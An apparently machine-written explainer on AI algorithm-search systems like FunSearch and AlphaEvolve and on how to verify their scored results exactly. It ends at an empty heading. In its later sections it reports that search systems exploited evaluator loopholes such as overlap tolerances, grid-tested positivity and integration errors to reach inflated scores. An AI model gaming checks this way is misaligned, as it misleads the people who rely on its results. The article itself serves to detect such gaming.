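# Testing and Proof in AI-Driven Algorithm Search: When to Trust Automatically Scored Solutions

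## How automated algorithm search works and what its scores measure

Automated algorithm search looks for algorithms and mathematical objects by trial and error on a very large scale. A language model writes many short programs, a computer runs and scores each one, and the best-scoring programs become the material for the next batch. A run ends with a program and its score, which sometimes beats every earlier result. In some cases the score is enough to establish the claimed result. In others it supports a much narrower claim than the headline, and occasionally it reflects a fault in the scoring code. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the score is computed.

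### The search loop

This line of work begins with FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced in December as the first system to make discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used the cap set problem as their main test. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings, made up of the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three different strings add up to zero in every position, in arithmetic modulo 3 (where 1 + 2 = 0). There are nine two-digit strings, and the largest cap set among them has four members, for instance 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 6,561 eight-digit strings, and nobody knows how large a cap set among them can be.

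Before a search can start, someone has to write a specification, which states precisely what a correct solution must do. For cap sets, the specification is that no three different strings in the set sum to zero. A person then writes the evaluator, the code that runs each candidate program and scores it. FunSearch's evaluator for this problem is a few lines long. It scores a genuine cap set by the number of strings it contains and gives no score to any other output.

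The person also supplies a starting program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed skeleton with one part left open. The skeleton ranks all the strings by priority, goes down the ranking, and adds each string that breaks no rule with those already chosen. The open part is the function that computes the priority, and its first version returned zero for every string. From there the loop runs without help:

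1. FunSearch draws two programs from its store, favouring short ones with high scores, and places them in a prompt, the worse one first. The prompt ends with the header of a third function that has no body yet.
2. The language model writes the body.
3. The evaluator runs the new program on the chosen inputs (here, several values of n) and combines the results into one score.
4. FunSearch throws out any program that crashes, overruns its time or memory, or returns something invalid. The others go into the store with their scores.
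5. The cycle starts again. Now and then FunSearch empties the weaker half of its separate populations and refills them from the stronger half, which keeps some variety without carrying dead ends along.

The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. For n = 8, the search found a cap set of 512 strings, beating the previous record of 496. For n from 3 to 7, it matched the known records.

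The language model, a fast coding model called Codey, had no special training on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that it used little of the mathematical context and mostly supplied varied, runnable programs with an occasional good idea. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a work in the philosophy of mathematics, classes the discovery as a form of enumerative search, in which a procedure generates possible answers and then tests them. If that is right, confidence in the 512 strings should rest entirely on the test. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, point out that only 4 of 140 independent runs found the set. This low success rate is important to anyone who wants to repeat the search or budget for it, but it doesn't affect whether the set is a cap set.

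Because the output is a program, people can also read it. On a related problem, the growth rate of cap sets as n increases, FunSearch first raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the best program treated its twelve coordinates as four groups of three. They restricted the search to objects with that kind of symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound was 2.756, so a wide range of values remained possible.

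### A score over many cases

FunSearch's other main problem, online bin packing, has a different kind of score. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go immediately into a bin of fixed capacity. The aim is to use few bins. An instance is one concrete input, such as the items 6, 5, 4 and 5 with bins of capacity 10. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. On this instance, it puts the 6 with the 4 and the two 5s together, using two bins.

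Unlike best fit, the rule that the search evolved uses the fullest available bin only when the item fills it almost exactly. Otherwise, it tends to choose a bin that will have more space left, which avoids small gaps that no later item can fill. The rule is a heuristic, used because it works well in practice, and nobody has proved how well it must work. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how far the number of bins it used exceeded a lower bound on the fewest possible. On lists of 100,000 items drawn from a Weibull distribution, a standard model for job sizes, the excess was 0.03%, against 3.79% for best fit. On the smallest of four standard benchmark sets, the difference was much smaller, 5.30% against 5.81%.

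The 0.03% is an average over the lists someone chose to run, so it doesn't establish how the rule will perform on other kinds of lists. The 512 doesn't have this limitation because it is a complete measurement of one object.

### AlphaEvolve and its open relatives

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which runs the same loop on a larger scale. FunSearch evolved one Python function of ten or twenty lines, whereas AlphaEvolve edits whole files of several hundred lines in any language. It can also spend hours evaluating one candidate and optimize several scores at once. It needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch needed millions, partly because its models are better. A model that needs less compute generates many candidates, and a stronger one occasionally produces better ideas. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying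 two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, down from the 49 required by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

Developers outside Google have built open systems with the same design, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. Google long kept its own system closed. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025, and the system became generally available in July 2026. The uses now extend well beyond mathematics, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a circuit in the company's next generation of AI chips and a set of database routines among them.

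*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months adjusting their stated goals as early results revealed constraints they had not thought to write down. The search uses only the specification that the evaluator enforces, which can be quite different from the one the expert has in mind.

### Searching for one object, or for a rule

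In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev et al., 2025), two Google DeepMind researchers and the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao ran AlphaEvolve in two ways, and the score means something different in each.

They used what they call search mode to find one good object of a fixed size. A call to a language model takes far longer than scoring, say, one graph, so if the model supplied the graphs directly, the computer would spend most of its time waiting for them. In search mode the model instead writes programs that look for the object. Each program gets the best object found so far and a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, in which it may try millions of variations. Its score is the score of the best object it finds. Early in a run, the best-scoring programs tend to make large, rough improvements, and later ones make fine adjustments. The programs are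 often hard to interpret, but that is acceptable here because the mathematician only needs the object.

The score may differ from the quantity in the claim. The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. To look for a better arrangement in eleven dimensions, Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and scored each arrangement by its total overlap, which the search tried to reduce to zero. Total overlap can register small improvements that would rarely change a count of non-overlapping spheres. But floating-point arithmetic seldom yields an exact zero. The search ended with an overlap of less than about 10⁻²⁰, and a separate mathematical argument turned that near-solution into an exact one.

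In generalizer mode, the model writes a single program that is supposed to work for every problem size, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. AlphaEvolve was used this way to search for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a full line in every direction. The points had three coordinates in arithmetic modulo a prime p. The evaluator scored each program by the average size of its sets over many large primes. One resulting construction has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points.

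An evaluator can't test every prime, so the general statement needed a proof. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula and an argument for it. They compared the formula with computed sizes for several primes. In one case they also had another system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a formal proof, which spells out every step in a language with fixed rules so that a computer can check it. For example, to prove formally that two even numbers have an even sum, one writes them as 2a and 2b and cites the rule that makes 2a + 2b equal to 2(a + b). A textbook would probably leave out the rule. In four dimensions, the argument involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, and the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

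### Sixty-seven problems

The Kakeya sets were one entry in a list of 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some solved and some open. Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. The paper's abstract, as revised on 22 December 2025, gives no counts, only "most" for the matches and "several" for the improvements. The figures of 75% matched and 20% improved describe a different list, the earlier and shorter one of Novikov and colleagues.

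Most of AlphaEvolve's improvements are small. The kissing number record in eleven dimensions went from 592 to 593, and an upper bound in a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets changed in the sixth decimal place. A few gains were larger. AlphaEvolve eventually raised the lower bound on one constant, which concerns a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself, from 0.8892 to 0.961. The system often needed expert advice to succeed. On a problem about sets of integers whose differences cover every number up to n, it beat the record only after the team showed it code for a classical construction. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months. The team, working mostly outside its specialities, needed a day or two for each.

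The failures are at least as useful for judging how reliable a score is. In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for the best constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, a standard tool of analysis. Mathematicians already know that the constant is about 1.5675, but AlphaEvolve reached only 1.5080 in search mode. People had once conjectured that the answer was 1.5, so without the later proof this score would have looked good, and the score alone would not have shown how far it was from the true constant.

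According to Georgiev and colleagues, the method suits problems in which the task is to build an object that a computer can score, preferably with a score that can improve in small steps. Novikov and colleagues rule out tasks that need experiments by hand because the search has to score candidates automatically. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score an attempt finely enough to guide the search. That limit applies to this kind of search, whereas Deep Think and AlphaProof work differently. A construction also bounds a quantity from only one side. The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the eleven-dimensional kissing number is at least 593, but finding better arrangements cannot lower the best proved upper limit, which is 868.

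### Correctness and performance

A single score often combines correctness, which is whether the answer is right, with performance, which is how good or fast it is. In the cap set evaluator, the first line tests correctness and the second measures performance. In matrix multiplication, an algorithm is correct if it returns the right product for every pair of matrices, and its performance is the number of multiplications it uses, in this case 48.

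The design of a search can ensure that every solution is valid, so that the tests need to measure only performance. FunSearch's bin-packing skeleton does this by offering the evolved rule only bins that have room for the item, which makes the packing legal whatever priorities the rule assigns. A system that rewrites whole files lacks this protection unless its developers add it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on speeding up computation with encrypted data, describes a loop that keeps only top-ranked correct programs. In such a loop, "correct" means only that a program passed the evaluator's checks, and a fault in the evaluator may let an incorrect program pass.

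Claims about performance can also be proved. A guarantee is a proved statement about every input of a stated kind, and bin packing has a simple one. The first-fit rule puts each item into the first bin with room and opens a new bin only if there is none. If two bins ended up at most half full, every item in the later bin would have fitted into the earlier one, and first fit would have put it there. So at most one bin is half full or less. If first fit uses m bins, the items together would therefore fill more than (m − 1)/2 bins. Any packing needs at least that much space, so m is never more than twice the smallest possible number of bins.

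FunSearch's rule has no comparable theorem, and Peran and colleagues list "None" under formal guarantees for this whole class of heuristics. Yet on the lists of 100,000 items, first fit used 4.00% more bins than the lower bound, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. The proof for first fit allows an excess of up to 100%, but it holds for every possible list, while the 0.03% was measured only on the test lists.

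## Stating what is claimed and what evidence could establish it

The theorem about first fit and the measurement of FunSearch's rule answer different questions, so neither can stand in for the other. Before weighing any result of an automated search, it helps to write down exactly what someone is claiming, because the logical form of the claim determines what evidence could establish it. Most results come down to one of five claims, or to several of them at once:

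- An object with a stated property exists. For example, there is a cap set of 512 eight-digit strings.
- An algorithm gives the right answer on every input. For example, a certain procedure with 48 multiplications finds the product of any two 4 × 4 matrices.
- An algorithm does well on average over a stated distribution, which is a rule for how likely each input is. Claims about bin-packing heuristics are usually of this kind.
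- An algorithm's cost grows at a stated rate. For example, Strassen's method multiplies two n × n matrices in at most a constant times n^2.81 operations.
- Nothing better exists. For example, no procedure of Strassen's type multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with only six multiplications.

### An object exists

An existence claim needs one example and a way to check it. FunSearch's 512 strings form a cap set if no three different strings among them sum to zero in every position, modulo 3. A checker can test this by going through the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs of strings instead of the more than 22 million triples. For each pair, it works out the only third string that would complete a zero sum and checks that it isn't in the set. Each digit of that third string must bring the sum in its position to a multiple of 3, so for 01 and 11 the third string has to be 21.

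The same procedure takes six steps on the cap set 00, 01, 10 and 11. The third strings are 02, 20, 22, 22, 21 and 12, and none of them is in the set.

Once the checker has also confirmed that the list holds 512 different strings of eight digits, the claim is settled, however the strings were found. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities for n = 8 at around 3^1,600. FunSearch examined only a tiny fraction of them, but that would matter only if the claim were about the sets it didn't examine.

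*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) lists FunSearch and AlphaEvolve among systems whose results have only empirical validation. Lehre argues that in theoretical computer science, designing an algorithm means producing both the algorithm and a proof that it gives the correct output on every instance within guaranteed resource limits. By that standard, the description is fair for heuristics such as the bin-packing rule, but it understates the evidence for the constructions. Running the 130,816 checks proves the claim because they cover every case in it.

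### Right on every input, by a finite check

Claims about every input are harder to establish because there are usually too many inputs to try. Sometimes, a theorem shows that a short list of checks covers them all.

Matrix multiplication is a good example. Write a₁₂ for the entry in row 1 and column 2 of a matrix A, and so on. When A and B are 2 × 2 matrices, the top right entry of their product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The textbook method uses eight multiplications for the whole product, and Strassen's uses seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out all seven, including these two:

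- ρ₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- ρ₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct top right entry. The calculation does not depend on particular values for the letters, so it holds for all values.

Every scheme of this type multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B, does this a fixed number of times, and builds each entry of the answer as a weighted sum of the results. For 4 × 4 matrices, expanding the brackets gives 16 × 16 = 256 possible terms in each of the 16 entries of the answer, or 4,096 coefficients. In a correct scheme, 64 of these equal 1 and the other 4,032 equal 0. A computer can check all of them in a fraction of a second, which is less time than it would take to try the scheme on a million random pairs of matrices. If every coefficient has the required value, the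 scheme is right for every pair, which random trials would not prove.

AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications passes this check, but the claim is incomplete without the kind of numbers the matrices contain. The scheme has complex coefficients, which would eliminate the saving for real matrices because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Dumas and colleagues solved this problem by finding an equivalent scheme with rational coefficients, which works in any number system that allows division by 2.

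Arithmetic modulo 2 doesn't allow division by 2, because 2 equals 0. Modulo 2, AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind program, had already found a scheme with 47 multiplications. A leftover term with coefficient 2 counts as zero there, so a scheme can be right modulo 2 and wrong for ordinary numbers. For ordinary numbers, the record was still 48 in October 2026, when *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of additions needed alongside the 48 multiplications.

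Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses the search for a 47-multiplication scheme as an open problem, and it shows how to state a claim well. It specifies the number system (complex) and what counts as a multiplication (additions and multiplications by fixed constants are free). It requires three rows of 16 coefficients for each multiplication, and it accepts exact fractions but not decimals, so rounding errors can't affect the check.

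Sorting networks allow a similar shortcut. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions, each of which compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. Sixteen different items have about 2 × 10¹³ possible orderings, and a computer testing a million a second would take eight months to test them all. A theorem called the zero-one principle reduces the job to testing the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strings of sixteen zeros and ones, which the same computer can do in less than a tenth of a second.

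The principle has a short proof. Suppose a network fails on some input and leaves, say, a 7 ahead of a 4. If we replace every item of 7 or more with a 1 and every smaller item with a 0, and run the network again, each comparison has the same effect as before, since swapping two equal digits changes nothing. The 1 that replaced the 7 therefore ends up ahead of the 0 that replaced the 4. So any network that fails on some input also fails on some string of zeros and ones, and a network that sorts all such strings sorts every input.

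A three-item sorting network that only compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, fails to sort some inputs. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3 and the string 1, 1, 0 into 1, 0, 1.

Both shortcuts depend on the candidate's form, and a program of another form can pass the same tests and still be wrong. For instance, a program might count the zeros in its input, print that many zeros, and fill the remaining places with ones. It would sort all 65,536 strings correctly but fail on any list of ordinary numbers. Someone therefore has to confirm that the candidate is a network of comparisons, or a scheme built from products of weighted sums, before relying on the finite check.

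### When no finite check covers every case

Most claims about every input have no shortcut of this kind, and for them even a very long run of successes can mislead. In 1919, for example, the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three. For n = 10, the numbers with an odd count are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, which is exactly half.

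The conjecture holds at every stopping point before 906,150,257, where it fails. An evaluator that tested the first 900 million cases would have given it a perfect score. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it must fail somewhere, and Minoru Tanaka found the first failure in 1980.

AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode also leads to claims that a program is correct on every input, which is why Georgiev and colleagues needed a proof for their Kakeya sets. Testing is much better at refuting such a claim than at establishing it. A single wrong answer refutes it, so it makes sense to test widely before anyone spends time on a proof.

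### Good on average

A score is direct evidence for a claim about an average. If the evaluator draws its instances at random from the stated distribution, the sample average estimates the average over the whole distribution, and standard statistics gives a margin of error. The claim must include the distribution, because otherwise nobody can tell which inputs the average covers.

An average score also gives little information about any single input. Suppose a program is wrong on 3 inputs in every 1,000. A test on 1,000 random inputs will find no errors about 5% of the time, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. So a program with a perfect score could still be wrong on a few inputs in a thousand, and those might all be of the same kind, such as the largest ones. That is acceptable for some uses, but claiming that a program has a low error rate is weaker than claiming that it is always right.

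### A stated rate of growth

A claim about how an algorithm's running time grows covers inputs of every size, including sizes that no one will ever run. For example, an algorithm that takes n² + 2^(n−100) steps takes 10,001 steps at n = 100, and every measurement up to that point would suggest that the number of steps grows like n². At n = 130 it takes more than a billion. A proof can rule out this behaviour, but measurements at a limited range of sizes can't.

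For matrix schemes, the proof is short and builds on the finite check. An n × n matrix can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and the 48-multiplication scheme can be applied to the blocks as if they were numbers. One multiplication of size n then becomes 48 multiplications of size n/4, plus some additions. If this step is repeated until the blocks are single numbers, multiplying two matrices with n = 4^k rows takes 48^k multiplications, or about n^2.7925. For n = 1,024, that is about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method and 1.07 billion for the textbook method.

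This argument works only if the scheme never relies on ab being equal to ba, which is true of numbers but not of matrices in general. In a footnote quoted in the forum discussion *New 4x4 algorithm found*, Novikov and colleagues point out that other algorithms use fewer than 49 multiplications but can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. So 48 is a record for schemes that support recursion. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on another forum, criticized the AlphaEvolve paper's introduction for its confusing wording about what the record was.

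A better growth rate doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is faster at a particular size, either. Counting additions as well as multiplications, Dumas and colleagues derive a leading term of 7.375 n^2.7925 for their 48-multiplication scheme and give 6 n^2.8074 for the standard refinement of Strassen's method. The two are equal when n is about a million, and for smaller matrices the Strassen refinement needs fewer operations despite its worse growth rate.

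Much better growth rates are possible in principle. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that there are algorithms whose operation counts grow at rates as close as one likes to n^ω. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof for every field, meaning every number system with the four usual operations, and also supplies a formal proof in the language Lean.

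The end of their argument shows why a growth rate needs a proof for all sizes. They prove that a^(4/3) is at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω) for every positive whole number a. Setting a = 10 gives only ω ≤ 2.88, a = 1,000 gives 2.48, and a = 1,000,000 gives 2.36. The bound falls to 2.25 only because the inequality holds for every a, however large.

### Nothing better exists

A claim that nothing better exists covers every possible alternative, so it needs a different kind of evidence from a score. One example is the claim that no cap set of two-digit strings has more than four members. The nine strings can be sorted into three groups by their first digit. The three strings in each group sum to zero, so a cap set can contain at most two of them. A cap set with five members would therefore have two from one group, two from another and one, called P, from the third.

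The eight strings other than P form four pairs, each of which sums to zero together with P. One pair is the rest of P's own group, which contributes no members. Each of the other three pairs can contribute at most one, so the set has at most four members including P, and a cap set of five is impossible. This argument covers every possible set without examining them one by one.

For longer strings, such proofs soon become much harder. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that the exact maximum is known only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For n = 7, the record that FunSearch matched is 236, according to a keynote talk by Romera-Paredes. Somebody may well beat 236, while 112 cannot be beaten, but the scores alone don't show this difference.

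When there is no proof that an object is the best possible, people often cite a search that found nothing better. The value of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a better object if one existed, which is usually unknown. FunSearch provides a rare estimate of this kind, because it found the 512 strings in 4 of 140 runs, according to Peran and colleagues. At that rate, ten runs would all miss them about 75% of the time, and even a hundred runs would all miss them more than 5% of the time. These figures apply only to objects the search can reach, and more runs would not help it find a better object outside the forms it explores.

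Even an old record may not be optimal. Strassen's 49 multiplications stood for 56 years before it was beaten. Novikov and colleagues suggest that many of the constructions AlphaEvolve only matched are probably optimal. It is some evidence for this that a new search stopped at the same value as decades of human work. But a language model learns from published mathematics, so it may well have missed the same ideas that mathematicians did.

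Strassen's seven multiplications are the minimum for 2 × 2 matrices. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) recounts that Winograd, and Hopcroft and Kerr, proved that six are not enough. There is no proof that 48 is the minimum for 4 × 4 matrices, and Epoch AI considers it unlikely to be.

More is known about ω, the exponent that sets the growth rate. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes a lower bound that OpenAI published on November 24, 2026. It matches the upper bound, which makes ω exactly 9/4. The proof starts from networks that look for repeated entries in a list. If ω were lower, one could compress many such networks into one, further than is possible.

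According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the paper proves that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, while the Lean version covers only calculations without division. For n = 4 the formula gives a minimum of 12, so the theorem can't show whether 47 multiplications are enough.

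The Lean version does settle another dispute. *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) states that the exponent is 2 over every field. Constructions of that type lead to algorithms that never divide by a matrix entry. The computer-checked theorem covers those algorithms, so the exponent can't be 2.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Sufficient evidence | Typical mistake |
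|---|---|---|
| An object with a stated property exists | The object itself and an exact check of the property | Judging the object by how the search found it |
| An algorithm is right on every input | A proof, or a finite check together with a theorem that it covers every input | Treating success on many inputs as success on all of them |
| An algorithm does well on average over a stated distribution | Scores on new random instances from that distribution, with a margin of error | Leaving out the distribution, or expecting the same average on other inputs |
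| An algorithm's cost grows at a stated rate | A proof that holds for all sizes | Reading the rate off a few timings, or assuming that a better rate means a faster program at practical sizes |
| Nothing better exists | A proof that rules out every alternative, or a search that provably covers them all | Treating an unsuccessful search or a long-standing record as proof |

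## Checking a found object or answer exactly

A cap set is easy to check exactly because its strings consist of whole digits. Many other constructions are lists of decimals, such as the positions and sizes of circles, and the evaluators that score them usually round their calculations and overlook small errors. A record of this kind needs a stricter check, which shouldn't rely on the program that found the object. The procedure has five steps:

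1. Save the object itself, with all its digits. A program that searches at random for 100 seconds may never find the same object again.
2. Write a second checker from the specification, without copying code from the evaluator, because copied code brings its mistakes along.
3. Replace floating-point numbers, which computers round to about 16 digits, with exact fractions or with intervals that are sure to contain the true value.
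4. Remove every tolerance, which is an allowance for small violations of the rules. If the object then fails, repair it and record its new value.
5. Publish the object and the checker so that other people can repeat the check.

Georgiev and colleagues used a second checker on the problem of overlapping thin triangles to cover as little area as possible. They computed the areas with a geometry library, then again by counting how many points of a dense sample fell inside a triangle. The two methods are so different that one mistake is unlikely to affect both. However, sampling only catches large errors. With a million random points in a square, the estimated share covered by the triangles is typically off by up to 0.0005, which is too imprecise to check a record that depends on the eighth decimal place.

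### Removing the tolerance from a packing record

A standard test for these systems is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1. The circles may have different sizes but may not overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes another search system, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586276.

Evaluators for circle packing often allow a small tolerance because of rounding. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A strict check would therefore report an overlap between circles of radius 0.1 and 0.2 whose centres are 0.3 apart, although these circles only touch. Accepting very small overlaps avoids such false alarms, but it also lets through packings whose circles do overlap slightly.

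Suppose one circle has centre (0.3, 0.3) and radius 0.3, and another has centre (0.6, 0.7) and radius 0.2. The squared distance between the centres is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, which equals the square of the sum of the radii, so the circles touch. If the second radius grows to 0.2000001, the square of the sum becomes 0.25000010000001 and the circles overlap. An evaluator that accepts overlaps of up to 0.000001 would pass the larger circle and give it a higher score.

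In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) used an evaluator with this tolerance of one millionth, and their best packing scored 2.635983099011548. To remove the overlaps, they cut each of the 26 radii by 0.00000001, which lowered the sum by 0.00000026 to 2.6359828390115476. The packing then passed AlphaEvolve's checker, which allows no overlap.

Whether such a small loss matters depends on the comparison. ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is about 0.00012, far more than the correction removes. But *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a packing with a sum of about 2.635983084918, which matches the best one listed on Packomania, a website that keeps packing records. ShinkaEvolve's packing appears to beat this sum with the tolerance but falls short without it.

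| Packing | Overlap allowed by the check | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | None | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, original | Up to 0.000001 | 2.635983099 |
| ShinkaEvolve, radii reduced | None | 2.635982839 |
| Agarwal | None, in exact fractions | 2.635983085 |

If an evaluator has a tolerance of one millionth, a program can add 0.0000005 to every radius in a valid packing and still pass. That raises the sum by 0.000013, so a smaller lead under such an evaluator may be entirely due to the tolerance. Reports also differ on the score obtained with the tolerance. *ThetaEvolve* gives ShinkaEvolve's record as 2.635983283 and its tolerance as one ten-millionth, but Lange and colleagues give different figures for both. Anyone who has the coordinates can calculate the sum without relying on either report.

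A tolerance can still be useful during the search. When Lange and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with the strict checker from the start, it needed more samples and reached only 2.6359777. They recommend searching with the relaxed rules and repairing the result afterwards.

Cutting every radius by the same amount is the simplest repair, but it wastes space around circles that already had room. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) describes a better repair, which keeps the centres fixed, adjusts the radii, and then enlarges the circles one at a time, starting with the smallest, until each has no room left. The repair leaves a margin of 10⁻¹⁵ because a floating-point checker with no tolerance can still miss an overlap smaller than its rounding error.

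Agarwal avoids rounding altogether. The packing is a file of 26 centres and radii with 50 decimal places each, and the checker reads every decimal as an exact fraction. It tests that each circle stays inside the four sides of the square, which takes 104 comparisons, and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. All 429 comparisons use only whole-number arithmetic. The checker compares squared distances, as in the example above, so it never has to take a square root, which usually can't be written as a fraction.

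The arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions was checked in a similar way. Novikov and colleagues published it as 593 points with whole-number coordinates. If no point is farther from the origin than the smallest distance between two of the points, then any two are at least 60 degrees apart as seen from the origin. This is exactly the condition for equal spheres in those directions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Because the coordinates are whole numbers, a computer can compare the squared distances without rounding.

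Publishing the object lets outsiders check it. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packings of 101 to 114 circles, which Packomania accepted after independent verification. Publishing too few digits makes later results hard to compare. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* notes in a footnote that some further packings might also be records, but the source for the old records lists only three decimal places.

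### Closing the gaps between test points

Some rules apply to infinitely many points, such as a requirement that a function be positive for every x between 0 and 1. An evaluator can't check every x, so it tests a grid of evenly spaced points, and the function can break the rule between them. This is called discretization error. Georgiev and colleagues list grid tests of positivity among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve used.

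Suppose an evaluator checks that a function is never negative by testing it at every multiple of 0.01. The function f(x) = (x − 0.005)² − 0.000001 passes every test, because the smallest value the evaluator computes is 0.000024, at x = 0 and x = 0.01. But f is negative between 0.004 and 0.006, and reaches −0.000001 at x = 0.005.

A finer grid would expose this function, but another function could dip between the finer grid's points. To rule out every dip, we need to know something about how the function behaves between test points, and a bound on its slope is often enough. Suppose the slope is never steeper than L, upwards or downwards, and the test points are h apart. Every x is then within h/2 of a test point, so the function can be at most L × h/2 lower at x than at that point. If every tested value is larger than L × h/2, the function is positive everywhere.

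Between 0 and 0.01, the slope of f is never steeper than 0.01. Between the two test points, f could therefore fall by as much as 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, which is more than its value of 0.000024 at each point, so these tests don't prove that f is positive. They would also be inconclusive for g(x) = (x − 0.005)² + 0.000001, which is positive. But if the test points are 0.0001 apart, g can fall by at most 0.0000005 between them, and every tested value is at least 0.000001, so 101 test points are enough to prove that g is positive on this interval.

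Interval arithmetic is another way to close the gap. It applies each step of a calculation to a whole range of numbers and produces a range guaranteed to contain every possible result. If x is between 0.01 and 0.02, then x − 0.005 is between 0.005 and 0.015, its square is between 0.000025 and 0.000225, and f(x) is between 0.000024 and 0.000224. This one calculation proves that f is positive for every x in that range.

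For x from 0 to 0.01, the difference x − 0.005 runs from −0.005 to 0.005 and its square runs from 0 to 0.000025, so f(x) lies between −0.000001 and 0.000024. The program can't conclude from this that f is positive, so it splits the interval into smaller pieces and tries again. It finds a violation once it evaluates f at 0.005. For g, the same calculation gives a range from 0.000001 to 0.000026, which proves in one step that g is positive on the whole interval.

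A good implementation rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so rounding can't produce a false proof. Rounding can still make the ranges too wide to be useful, and so can the way a formula is written. For example, f(x) can be multiplied out to x² − 0.01x + 0.000024. For x from 0.01 to 0.02, interval arithmetic now gives a range from −0.000076 to 0.000324, because it treats the two appearances of x as independent. The result is still correct, but it no longer proves that f is positive.

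Agarwal uses both methods to prove that no packing of 26 circles can have a sum above 2.71692. One step requires an upper limit on a function over an interval. The function is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, so it never rises above its tangent lines. Agarwal can therefore show that it stays below 0.263 throughout by computing its value and slope at a single point, using intervals whose ends are exact fractions. The limit of 2.71692 is about 3% above the sum for the best known packing, so it doesn't prove that packing optimal.

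A grid test can be exact if the object is chosen carefully. AlphaEvolve's record of 0.961, for the constant concerning a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself, came from a function made of 50,000 flat steps of equal width. The overlap of such a function changes linearly between evenly spaced shifts, so its largest value must occur at one of those shifts. Georgiev and colleagues recommend step functions for a related problem, in which AlphaEvolve could propose any function and got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the numerical integration.

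### A faster checker written by AlphaEvolve

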